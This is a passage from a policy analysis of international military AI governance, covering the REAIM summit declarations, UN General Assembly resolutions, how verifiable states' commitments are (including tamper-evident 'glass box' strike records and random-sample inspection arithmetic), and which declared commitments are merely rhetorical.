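The training clause now comes closest to specifying who must do what, and when. In 2023 it covered only the personnel who use AI, who had to understand it "sufficiently". The 2026 clause adds everyone in the chain of command and calls for a structured period of training before operational use. Including the chain of command matters especially for decision-support software, because the officer who approves a strike is often not the person using the software.

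On accountability, the Call promises to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible. The Blueprint sounds firmer, stating that responsibility can never pass to machines, but it doesn't set out any actions. The Pathways says states should keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents. It says they should also consider digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations.

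The REAIM text includes several ideas, such as traceability, that the CCW's experts cut from their weapons text seven months later. The difference probably has less to do with the subject than with which states took part. The United States and Israel could block a text in Geneva, whereas they could simply stay out of the Pathways.

### Decision support

The 2026 clause on decision support is the first in the series to state what such software is for. Its endorsers agreed that the right degree of human involvement depends on the operation, the function, the technology and "human factors such as training and fatigue".

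Software might propose 80 targets an hour to one officer near the end of a night shift, leaving 45 seconds for each. A human formally makes every decision, so this would satisfy a rule that required only human involvement. The clause in the Pathways also requires the officer's commander to ask whether a tired person can exercise judgement in 45 seconds. But the endorsers set no minimum time and no maximum number of targets, so the commander could decide that 45 seconds is enough.

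The 2023 Call included an early version of this idea when it asked for oversight that took account of people's limited time and capacity. China and the United States both endorsed that sentence. It is the closest they have come to a joint position on software that advises officers, although it doesn't name such software.

### What became weaker

The data clause was most detailed in the earliest of the three texts, from 2023. It covered collection, use, sharing, archiving and deletion, and it called for controls on data protection and quality from the early design phase, including for training data. A year later the endorsers only acknowledged a need for further discussion. The 2026 clause is practical again, but it concerns attackers who steal data or "poison" it, for example by planting false examples in a system's training data. It protects an army from its enemies, whereas the 2023 clause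 also offered some protection to the people whose data the army holds.

The wording on bias changed in a similar way. A system is biased if its errors fall systematically on certain groups or situations, as when it mistakes farm tools for rifles because its training images came from cities. The Blueprint called for safeguards to reduce the resulting risks. The Pathways lists bias among the challenges that progress in "AI assurance", the work of establishing that a system is reliable and secure, can address, which a government could agree with while leaving the work to researchers.

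The nuclear clause disappeared altogether. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school, finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That can only be part of the explanation, since the Blueprint's clause repeated a pledge the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, and some Latin American states had also objected to the clause.

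RSIS also compares the Pathways with the work of the Global Commission on REAIM, an independent body that the 2023 summit set up to advise governments. The commission made five core recommendations in September 2025. RSIS finds two of them in the Pathways, which are to base military AI on law and ethical principles and to adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility. The Pathways omits the other three, which are a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. It does include a looser version of the expert network, by promoting regional centres of excellence and directories of contact points. States seem to have most readily accepted the recommendations they could carry out domestically.

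### Sharing information

All three texts encourage states to exchange good practices, which a government can do by sending an official to a seminar. The 2026 text lists what states should share: national policies, governance structures, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments. It also suggests visits to facilities, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis so that an accident does not escalate.

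States agreed to the longer list only with the qualifier "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide what to withhold. A defence ministry could still publish the name of the office that approves AI projects, and the questions its lawyers ask, without revealing how any system works. Britain and the United States have already published much of this. If a government has published nothing, other states can at least use the list to decide what to request.

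### Who signed, and why fewer did

| Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 on the host's later list | No | No |

Sources differ on how many states initially endorsed the Call. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia. Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra (2023) announced in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* that more than 60 countries had endorsed it.

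In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed. The total was 40 by 26 February 2026, according to RSIS, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. Late additions are normal because some governments need time to clear a text, but delays don't account for the whole drop, since Hoekstra had the support of 60 states before the delegates left The Hague.

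*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, gives three other reasons for countries' reluctance to sign. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting limits that their adversaries do not.

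The dilemma applies to a ban on a useful weapon, but it applies less to the Pathways, because most of its clauses would make an army better at its job. A state that trains its officers before giving them targeting software benefits even if its rivals don't do the same. But training takes time, which matters to a government that thinks it is in a race.

Afina's explanation is the most useful for interpreting the numbers. If the text becomes more demanding, fewer states will endorse it even if no government changes its policy. A ministry that could endorse "national strategies" in 2024 might object in 2026 to a responsible AI officer and lifelong audit trails.

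The names on the Spanish list support this reading. The list includes 22 of the EU's 27 members. The other five (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia) had all sponsored the General Assembly's resolution on military AI two months before the summit, according to the list of sponsors that Bruun and colleagues give. They are probably not missing from the Spanish list because they oppose the subject.

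China's absence does not show a change either, since it had already declined the Blueprint. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that China recommended working through the UN when it endorsed the Call in 2023. The American absence, however, does reflect a new policy. The Pentagon had redefined "Responsible AI" the month before the summit, and the United States had just reversed its vote on the same subject in New York. Its older principles remain in place, so its conduct may have changed less than its diplomacy.

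### The General Assembly takes up the subject

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. According to the United Nations' *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), international law, including human rights law as well as international humanitarian law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. This is broader than the CCW's weapons text of September 2026. The United States voted for the resolution and was among the 22 sponsors of the draft, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

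The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. His report of June 2025 drew on 49 submissions, of which 31 came from states. A year earlier, 73 states had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have better-developed positions on such weapons. The 31 states are only 16% of the UN's members, which limits what the report can show about agreement.

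Many of those that replied wanted governance to depend on how armed forces use AI, not on the technology itself, and to cover the whole life cycle from design onwards. They called for well-defined uses, steps against bias, and systems that people can understand and trace. Many contributors thought the risks were greatest where AI supports decisions on the use of force. This suggests that governments worry about decision-support systems even though they say little about them in their declarations. Some objected to initiatives outside the UN, arguing that these could fragment the effort. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

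The Assembly took a small step towards one in December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the resolution with 66 other states. According to the United Nations record, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China, Poland and Türkiye neither opposed it nor abstained, although all three abstained on autonomous weapons the same day. Poland and Türkiye were also among the sponsors of 80/58, so caution about rules for weapons does not always extend to military AI in general.

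According to the Arms Control Association, the United States explained its reversal by warning against "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting, followed by a factual summary from the UN's disarmament office, so the objection makes sense only as a warning about where such meetings might lead.

The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. According to Klare, the proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on any of them, but many were concerned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement and so increase the danger to civilians. They largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and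 South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to think about what the Assembly should do next.

On 30 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. If the dialogue continues each year, it could become the permanent forum that the Global Commission wanted and the Pathways left out. It would also give the American warning more substance, because a standing process can produce rules that a single meeting cannot. The vote was in committee, and in both previous years the full Assembly adopted the text in December.

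The UN resolutions have far more supporters than the summit texts because they commit states to much less. A state that voted for 80/58 agreed to further talks, while one that endorsed the Pathways accepted, at least politically, that its armed forces should keep records and train people before they use a system.

### Where the main powers overlap

The table below compares the United States, China, Russia, NATO and the EU on six subjects. It uses the American principles and Political Declaration, China's general papers and its endorsement of the 2023 Call, Russia's replies to the UN, and NATO's six principles. The EU column shows what 22 member states accepted in the Pathways. A dash means no specific commitment on military AI is known.

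The last column shows whether an overlap is in wording only, in conduct, or in both conduct and conditions.

Among the principles of conduct, operator training has the widest agreement, with support from the United States, China and the EU members. Russia mentions it too, but only as one of several ways to exercise human control over weapons. The strongest agreement is between the United States and NATO on testing, which is to be expected because NATO's principles closely resemble the Pentagon's. All five accept that people remain responsible, but they name different people or none. They have the least in common on decision support, although it is the non-weapon use of AI closest to a decision to kill.

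| Commitment | United States | China | Russia | NATO | EU members | Depth of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Throughout a system's life | Tests graded by risk | Tests in real conditions, as one option for weapons | Throughout a system's life | For defined uses, with requirements in procurement | Conduct and conditions: US, NATO. Conduct: EU members. Wording: China, Russia |
| Training | For those who use AI or approve its use | For operators | Trained operators only, as one option for weapons | – | For operators and commanders, before use | Conduct: US, China, EU members. Wording: Russia |
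| Bias | Steps to minimise it | Users should understand it (2023 Call) | – | Steps to minimise it | A challenge for AI assurance | Conduct: US, NATO. Wording: China, EU members |
| Data | Sources that defence staff can audit | Lawful handling and quality controls (2023 Call) | – | Sources open to review | Protection against theft and tampering | Conduct: US, NATO. Wording: China, EU members |
| Accountability | Personnel remain responsible | An accountability mechanism | The official who orders a weapon's use | Clear human responsibility | Audit trails and clear chains of command | Wording: all five |
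| Decision support | Training against over-reliance | Human oversight of AI in general (2023 Call) | – | Appropriate interaction between people and machines | Software supports judgement and does not replace it | Wording: all except Russia |

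## Which shared commitments could be checked, and how?

Outsiders could check six of the ten commitments below, but only if the state concerned opened its files. The other four are worded so loosely that even full access would not settle whether a state had kept them. The table applies the four questions about breaches, traces, access and secrets to each commitment. Each grade is based on the wording that several governments share, which is often weaker than the best national version.

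| Commitment | What would be a breach | Trace | Who can see it | Secrets at risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of new weapons | Using a weapon that no lawyer has reviewed, if the state accepts the duty | A dated legal opinion | Ministry lawyers | Few in the date, many in the opinion | Checkable with cooperation |
| Senior approval | Unclear: each state decides which systems need senior oversight | Signatures, if the state requires them | The ministry | Few | Not checkable as worded |
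| Testing for defined uses | Fielding a system without tests for its declared use | Test plans and reports | Test centres and suppliers | Many: reports show where the system fails | Checkable with cooperation |
| Training | Letting an untrained person operate the system | Course and test records | Training schools | Few | Checkable with cooperation |
| Ability to deactivate | Fielding a system that nobody can stop or bring back under control | The design and a live demonstration | The manufacturer and the forces | Some: details of the stop signal could help a hijacker | Checkable with cooperation |
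| Limits of area and time | Launching without limits, or attacking outside them | Mission file and navigation log | The unit | Many: the files show tactics | Checkable with cooperation |
| Human control and judgement over force | Unclear: states have agreed no minimum | Whatever the state chooses to log | The unit | Many | Not checkable as worded |
| Human accountability | Unclear: a state can always name somebody afterwards | Written orders, if any | The chain of command | Some | Not checkable as worded |
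| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Having a machine that can order a launch by itself | The design of the command system | A small number of officials | Nearly everything | Checkable with cooperation, in theory |
| Sharing information | Unclear: each state decides what it can release | Published documents | Everyone | Whatever the state releases | Not checkable as worded |

In the six rows with the middle grade, an inspector could confirm that something exists or took place, but could seldom judge how good it was. For legal review, a ministry could show the inspector the weapon's name and the date of the lawyer's opinion without showing the opinion itself, which will describe what the weapon does and how the armed forces plan to use it. The inspector would learn that the review came before the weapon's first use, but not whether it was thorough.

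A demonstration could show whether a weapon obeys a stop command, but only under the conditions tested. In battle, an enemy may block the command by jamming the radio link. Limits on area and time are easier to check, because a navigation log shows where a weapon went, and wreckage found outside the declared area could contradict the log. But no shared text sets a maximum, so letting a weapon search a whole province for a week would still count as setting a limit.

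The grade for the nuclear pledge is generous. In practice, no nuclear power will let a rival study the design of its command system, and a rival that did study it would still worry about a second, hidden route for the launch order.

Better wording would raise all four of the lowest grades, and three of the changes would be easy to make. For senior approval, other states could list the responsible officials and the stages of approval, as US Directive 3000.09 does. Accountability would become checkable with cooperation if states had to record, before each mission, which officer answers for it. Anyone could check a promise to publish a particular document, such as the procedure for legal reviews, by a given date.

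Human control over force would be the hardest commitment to make checkable. States would have to agree on something an inspector can look for, such as an identified person's authorisation of each attack. That requirement would rule out weapons that choose their own targets within limits set beforehand, which the United States, Russia and Türkiye all want to keep legal.

### Why software is harder to check than a missile

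The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons because their warheads differed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this case with AI. Both sides could agree on what a neutron count meant, but no measurement of an AI system yet gives a result that experts everywhere would accept as proof of how it will behave. Research that tries to explain models from their internal workings has not reached that standard either.

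Even a perfect inspection of an autonomous weapon could soon be out of date, because the weapon's software can change afterwards. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the scientists' group ICRAC, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) considered a weapon that finds, tracks and ranks targets but waits for a person to approve an attack. A single software switch could remove the need for approval. Counts of the warheads on a missile are less vulnerable to this problem, because a software update cannot add warheads.

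Autonomy is also invisible from the outside. Gubrud (2014) points out in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a drone with neither a cockpit nor a radio link presumably operates alone. But a drone with a link may also be able to operate alone.

A state could offer its code and test results as proof of compliance, but a report that the software misses tanks under wet camouflage nets, for example, would show adversaries how to hide their tanks. Even the code might not be enough, since long programs are hard to read and a state that wanted to cheat could disguise the relevant part. Gubrud and Altmann concluded that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible". They were more hopeful about detecting development, because a powerful autonomous weapon needs extensive trials and large trials are hard to hide. That argument was reasonable in 2013,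 but simulation may have weakened it by replacing some physical trials.

The conflict between proving compliance and staying secure is much older than AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. For a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side that it would detect cheating, but not so much that the monitored state becomes easier to attack. If every inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also make that state too vulnerable, no deal is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

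They find this pattern in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have shown its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of those years covered only the largest warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself.

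Coe and Vaynman's model shows why software is such a bad case. Suppose a state has agreed not to build a weapon and admits no inspectors. In each period, a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it has not succeeded, the rival's spies and satellites detect it with probability τ. Everyone learns of a success at once, so the chance that the cheating comes to light in a given period is:

exposure = λ + τ(1 − λ)

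The deal survives only if the chance of exposure, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the deal collapsed, outweighs the expected gain from cheating. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose λ is 5%. If satellites have a 60% chance of spotting the work, as they might with missile silos, the chance of exposure is 62%. If spies have a 5% chance of spotting a change in software, it is about 10%. For a hidden autonomous mode, even 10% is an overestimate. The programme could succeed without anyone noticing until the next war, which would leave the chance of exposure at only about 5%.

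Military AI faces the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, and also a limit on what any amount of openness can prove. They assume that arming is not inherently hard to observe, so a state can always prove its compliance by granting enough access. This is right for tanks and shipyards but too hopeful for AI, because complete access on the day of an inspection proves nothing about how a software switch will be set the next day.

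*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by their level of oversight and found that nearly 40% had none. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Unverified rules can still work. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, neither of which has any compliance measures. However, armies gave up little by accepting those bans, whereas they expect large benefits from autonomy.

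### Checks that need little access

Publishing the rules is the easiest step, and the later ones depend on it because nobody can check conduct against a secret rule. UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* recommend that governments write a strategy for AI in defence, partly so that other states know what to expect and the public can oversee it. The guidelines also cover creating oversight and verification mechanisms and recording incidents.

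An audit can then compare the published rule with the files. The auditor needs a security clearance and independence from the ministry, and has to publish findings without describing the weapons. The US Government Accountability Office did roughly this in 2026. Without seeing any weapon files, foreign governments could read how many posts the Pentagon's oversight office had filled. An audit of legal reviews could likewise report how many new weapons the forces fielded in a year and how many had a signed review. Rivals would still have to trust the auditor, and neither China nor Russia is known to have published anything comparable.

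Procurement terms give a ministry leverage over its suppliers. A side event in Geneva in March 2026, which UNODA lists, presented research by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI on buying military AI. Procurement is the stage at which a ministry specifies how people will interact with a system, conducts legal reviews and has engineers establish that the system is dependable. A principle such as traceability could pass through a contract like this:

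1. The ministry requires the software to log every target it proposes and every response by the operator.
2. The supplier demonstrates the log in a realistic trial.
3. The ministry withholds payment until the log works.
4. An auditor later compares the contract, the trial report and the system in service.

The supplier cooperates because it wants the money, as applicants to the European Defence Fund do. If the weapon is for export, the buyer's engineers can also examine it, so a second government sees some of the evidence. UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office have published a voluntary framework for companies that sell military AI, and such contracts could take common terms from it. But the ministry writes the terms and can drop them.

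Exchanges of practice have unusually broad support. The United States and India both proposed them in September 2026, and Russia has said it would accept a voluntary exchange on legal reviews. States also have a financial reason to take part, because reviews of autonomous weapons need expensive technical tests. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* argues that states could reduce the cost by sharing information.

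An exchange on weapons reviews would be more useful if each delegation's lawyers reviewed the same fictional weapon than if delegations read prepared statements. The exercise would show whether a state has a working procedure, what its lawyers ask and where they would refuse approval, without exposing secrets about real weapons. It could use existing material from UNIDIR, which scheduled four workshops for delegates during the Geneva group's last session, each about a realistic use of autonomous weapons and the legal questions it raises. If an official could not say who would sign the review, that would point to a possible gap in the state's procedure, but a good performance would not prove that the state reviews its real weapons in the same way.

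States could go further by adapting older arrangements for conventional forces. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes building on the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe, North America and Central Asia agreed to exchange data on their forces, announce large exercises and accept some inspections. An AI version might require states to announce any exercise with more than a given number of autonomous weapons. Other governments could partly check compliance from outside, because they can see a large exercise by satellite and would know whether they had been notified.

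These are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make a state's conduct easier for others to understand. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) presents them as a way around the deadlock in talks on military AI, in which governments think they must choose between security and law. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for limits on military AI, since countries are still working out their own policies, and that transparency could come first. Both arguments are sensible as long as nobody mistakes the measures for verification, since a state can attend every seminar and still keep a hidden mode in its drones.

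With an incident channel, like the one that Trump and Xi agreed to set up, a state could check without any inspection whether another had kept a commitment to report certain incidents within an hour. Suppose a drone crosses a border and fires. The government that owns it calls the other, blames a malfunction and promises to preserve the logs, then sends an explanation some days later. The other government cannot verify what it is told on the call, but it knows whether and when the call came, and it can compare the later explanation with its own radar tracks and the wreckage.

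### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

None of these measures shows whether a person authorised a particular attack. For that, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a record that the state keeps but cannot alter unnoticed. Their design relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and a change of even one bit in the file produces a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The scheme would work as follows:

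1. When an operator authorises an attack, the control console saves what was on the screen, the command, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A sealed device on the console calculates the hash of this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because everyone would know its hardware and software.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
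4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly visit to test the boxes and copy the hashes and times. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for its record, calculates the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

A match shows that the record existed at the time of the attack and that nobody has changed it since. The two clocks show that the command came before the shot. The organisation learns nothing about other attacks, and a thief who stole its database would have only meaningless strings of characters. The state discloses a record only when there is a specific reason to ask for it, which eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

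The design also lets inspectors look for evidence of a human decision in each attack, rather than search a weapon's code for a mode that may be well hidden. Gubrud argues that this check is feasible even if verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such is not.

The scheme has gaps, some of which Gubrud and Altmann admit. Proving that a particular person gave the command is difficult, so they suggest filming the operator's hands and issuing physical keys that each officer must guard. A state could also keep unregistered weapons without glass boxes. The scheme also needs a working link between console and weapon at the time of the attack. A drone that hunts radars for two hours in radio silence could carry only a record of its launch. That record would show that an officer authorised a search area, but not that anyone chose the radar it hit.

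That last gap could be useful because states disagree about whether setting limits in advance is enough control, and the records would at least show how often their forces rely on such limits.

### What a random check would find

Gubrud suggests adding a quota of routine, random inspections to the inquiries into suspicious attacks. The arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose a state has carried out 5,000 strikes with registered weapons, and 100 of them, or 2%, lacked authorisation. An inspector picks records at random. Each has a 98% chance of being in order, so the chance that 100 records are all in order is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance of finding at least one unauthorised strike is the remainder:

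1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With 150 records it rises to about 95%. The inspector would open only 3% of the files, which limits how much the state reveals. The percentage depends far more on the size of the sample than on the total number of strikes, so a state with 50,000 strikes would need to show hardly any more records.

| Share of strikes without authorisation | 100 records | 150 records | 300 records |
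|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 63% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 14% | 26% |

The bottom row shows that the method can miss rare violations. A state that broke the rule once in a thousand strikes would probably escape a check of 300 records, and the missed violation might be a serious one. A clean sample of 150 supports the claim that fewer than about 2% of strikes lacked authorisation, but it can't show that none did. A single bad record doesn't prove a policy of cheating either, since it may be a clerical error. States would have to agree in advance how many bad records should start an inquiry.

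These figures hold only if the records are complete. If the state deletes the files of all 100 unauthorised strikes, the inspector draws from the 4,900 that remain and finds nothing, however large the sample. If it deletes half of them, about 1% of the remaining files record unauthorised strikes, and the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one falls from 87% to 64%. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because the inspector would only be reading more of the files that the state chose to keep.

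The inspector needs a list of strikes that is independent of the records. The glass boxes on the weapons could supply it, since they log each firing whether or not a command arrived. Ammunition accounts and satellite images of damage could roughly cross-check it. The inspector then picks firings at random from the list and asks for the matching records. If the state cannot produce a record, that strike counts as a breach, and the chance of detection returns to 87%. Nuclear inspectors use a similar presumption. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation.

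Complete records can still mislead if approval was a formality. If an officer approved all 5,000 strikes, each within two seconds and without reading the screen, every file would still have a name, a time and an intact hash, and the random check would find no breach in any sample. The check can establish whether somebody authorised the strikes, but not whether anybody exercised judgement.

Logging the time between proposal and approval would help a little. A median of two seconds would give an inspector good reason for concern, but a unit that knew about the measure could wait 30 seconds before clicking. A better test would be to insert false proposals during exercises, such as an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier, and count how many the operators reject. If they approve nine out of ten, their signatures on real strikes are weak evidence of judgement. The state would have to run the test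 and share the result, and operators may be more careful in an exercise than in the tenth hour of a shift, but the rejection rate would still provide evidence about their judgement that signatures alone don't.

### What carries over from data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements is about data centres, where companies train and run large models. It focuses on hardware because chips can be counted. Software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, as the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly concentrates on general-purpose systems and mentions autonomous weapons as a separate target for regulation.

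According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These layers are meant for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Their list of possible rules includes limits on military models, but they warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow uses.

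The warning applies to most weapons. A drone that recognises vehicles runs on a small computer, so counting chips cannot find it. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of verification methods, relies on an estimate that inspectors could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It leaves open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, and says that deliberate concealment needs more study. Because these methods struggle to find a hidden facility, they will not find a hidden mode in a drone.

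Location checks are no better suited to military AI. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a trusted server can estimate its distance from a chip by timing the chip's reply. This suits a data centre that stays in one place and has a permanent connection. No army would let its weapons answer such signals in wartime, because the replies would help an enemy find them.

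Sealed records carry over much better. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to fingerprint all data that enter or leave a group of AI computers, where the data centre connects to the outside world. Like the glass box, this is meant to tie a party to what happened without publishing it. Avoiding the need for mutually trusted processors matters for weapons too, because Gubrud and Altmann need a device that both rivals believe nobody has tampered with, and each side will suspect any processor that the other could have built or modified. A way to do this would remove one of the main objections to their scheme, although an army has thousands of moving connections to watch, while a data centre has a few fixed ones.

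*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but labour-intensive, and notes that it cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that audits capable of detecting active deception are not yet feasible. The same limits apply in a drone hangar, where continuous monitoring matters more because operators can change a drone's software in minutes.

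People may be the most promising source of evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, but say their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. This suggests that these methods would be better at exposing a large programme to develop and test a forbidden weapon, which needs engineers, range staff and crews, than one technician who changes a setting. Soldiers also face harsher penalties than company employees for revealing secrets, so a treaty would have to protect people who report violations.

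Some military decision-support systems may depend on large general-purpose models that run on a remote cluster of chips, and the data-centre methods suit these systems well. Baker and colleagues think that security features in chips and network taps might eventually verify compliance with rules on even small-scale use of such models. An inspector might then confirm which version of a model was used to propose targets, and whether that version had passed its tests. That would make the shared commitment on testing partly checkable in the area where the main powers agree least. The technology isn't ready, since Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around the chip and network methods until much more research is done.

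States should start research on verification before there is a treaty. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes from the nuclear case that states should develop inspection methods that protect secrets, and set up an incomplete system early so that they can close its gaps quickly once the political will exists. For weapons, states could do the equivalent by putting tamper-evident logs in their own systems now and keeping the records to themselves. The logs would help commanders investigate accidents. If governments later agreed to random checks, they would already have records to draw from, which they could not create after the fact.

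## Which declared points are only rhetorical?

Some commitments on military AI are hard to check because the evidence is secret. Others are rhetorical, meaning that a state can keep them without acting any differently. The wording usually shows this in one of four ways.

Some commitments are only rhetorical because nothing would breach them. In its 2025 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that military AI should "contribute to maintaining peace". Every army claims to do that, including armies on opposite sides of the same border, so no news report could show that the government had broken the commitment.

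A definition can also be so narrow that almost nothing falls under it. Russia describes lethal autonomous weapons as working "without any involvement of the operator". Somebody has to launch a weapon, so a promise about such weapons would apply to almost no weapons at all. China's five criteria for a banned weapon have much the same effect.

In other cases the state is the only judge of its own compliance. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it decides both what level is appropriate and whether it has met that level.

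Finally, a qualifier can cancel the commitment. The 2026 REAIM text, which 22 EU members endorsed, encourages states to explore visits to one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security", so a government that never admits a visitor can say that no visit was feasible.

A state may be sincere about a point that is only rhetorical, and may do more than the point requires, but other governments can't tell that from the wording.

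### China and military advantage

China's statements on military advantage sound like a promise not to seek it. In its 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It added that military AI must never be used to start a war or "pursue hegemony". China repeated the sentence about absolute advantage in 2025.

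A principle against seeking "absolute" military advantage restricts little, because an army can seek a large advantage over every likely enemy without seeking an absolute one, and no government would describe its own aim as absolute advantage. China mostly uses the word "absolute" about other countries. In its white paper of November 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused "a certain country" of pursuing "absolute security" through Golden Dome, the American missile defence project.

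In March 2026, responding to reports about American forces, China's defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to TRT World. A rule against exploiting a lead does not restrict a state that thinks it is behind. It would constrain China only if China moved ahead, and China would then decide for itself whether its dominance was absolute.

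A month later, PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, urged the forces to adopt AI faster, calling a rapid transformation necessary to gain the advantage in future warfare (Liu, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). Seeking an advantage doesn't breach a pledge not to seek an absolute one, so the pledge evidently rules out very little.

Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, find that Chinese military writers want AI to help commanders process information and act faster than an adversary. They call Beijing's criticism of American battlefield AI hypocritical, which seems fair. But they also find that these writers consistently stress human control and warn that repeated errors could destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions. China's public statements on human control have some counterpart in its own military debate, while its statements on military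 advantage seem to have none.

China's statement that it will not join an AI arms race is similarly weak, because the same sentence says that China builds its forces in accordance with "global military revolution trends". Keeping up with other countries' weapons is a large part of what people mean by an arms race.

### "Responsible", "human-centric" and "as appropriate"

Western governments prefer the word "responsible". After the first REAIM summit, Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023) quoted legal and policy researchers Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis, who had called the concept "more or less an empty shell". The article argues that this vagueness suits governments because each can define responsibility for itself, issue its own declaration instead of negotiating shared rules, and imply that its rivals' uses are irresponsible. China also calls for "prudent and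 responsible" military AI, so the word doesn't distinguish its position from Western ones.

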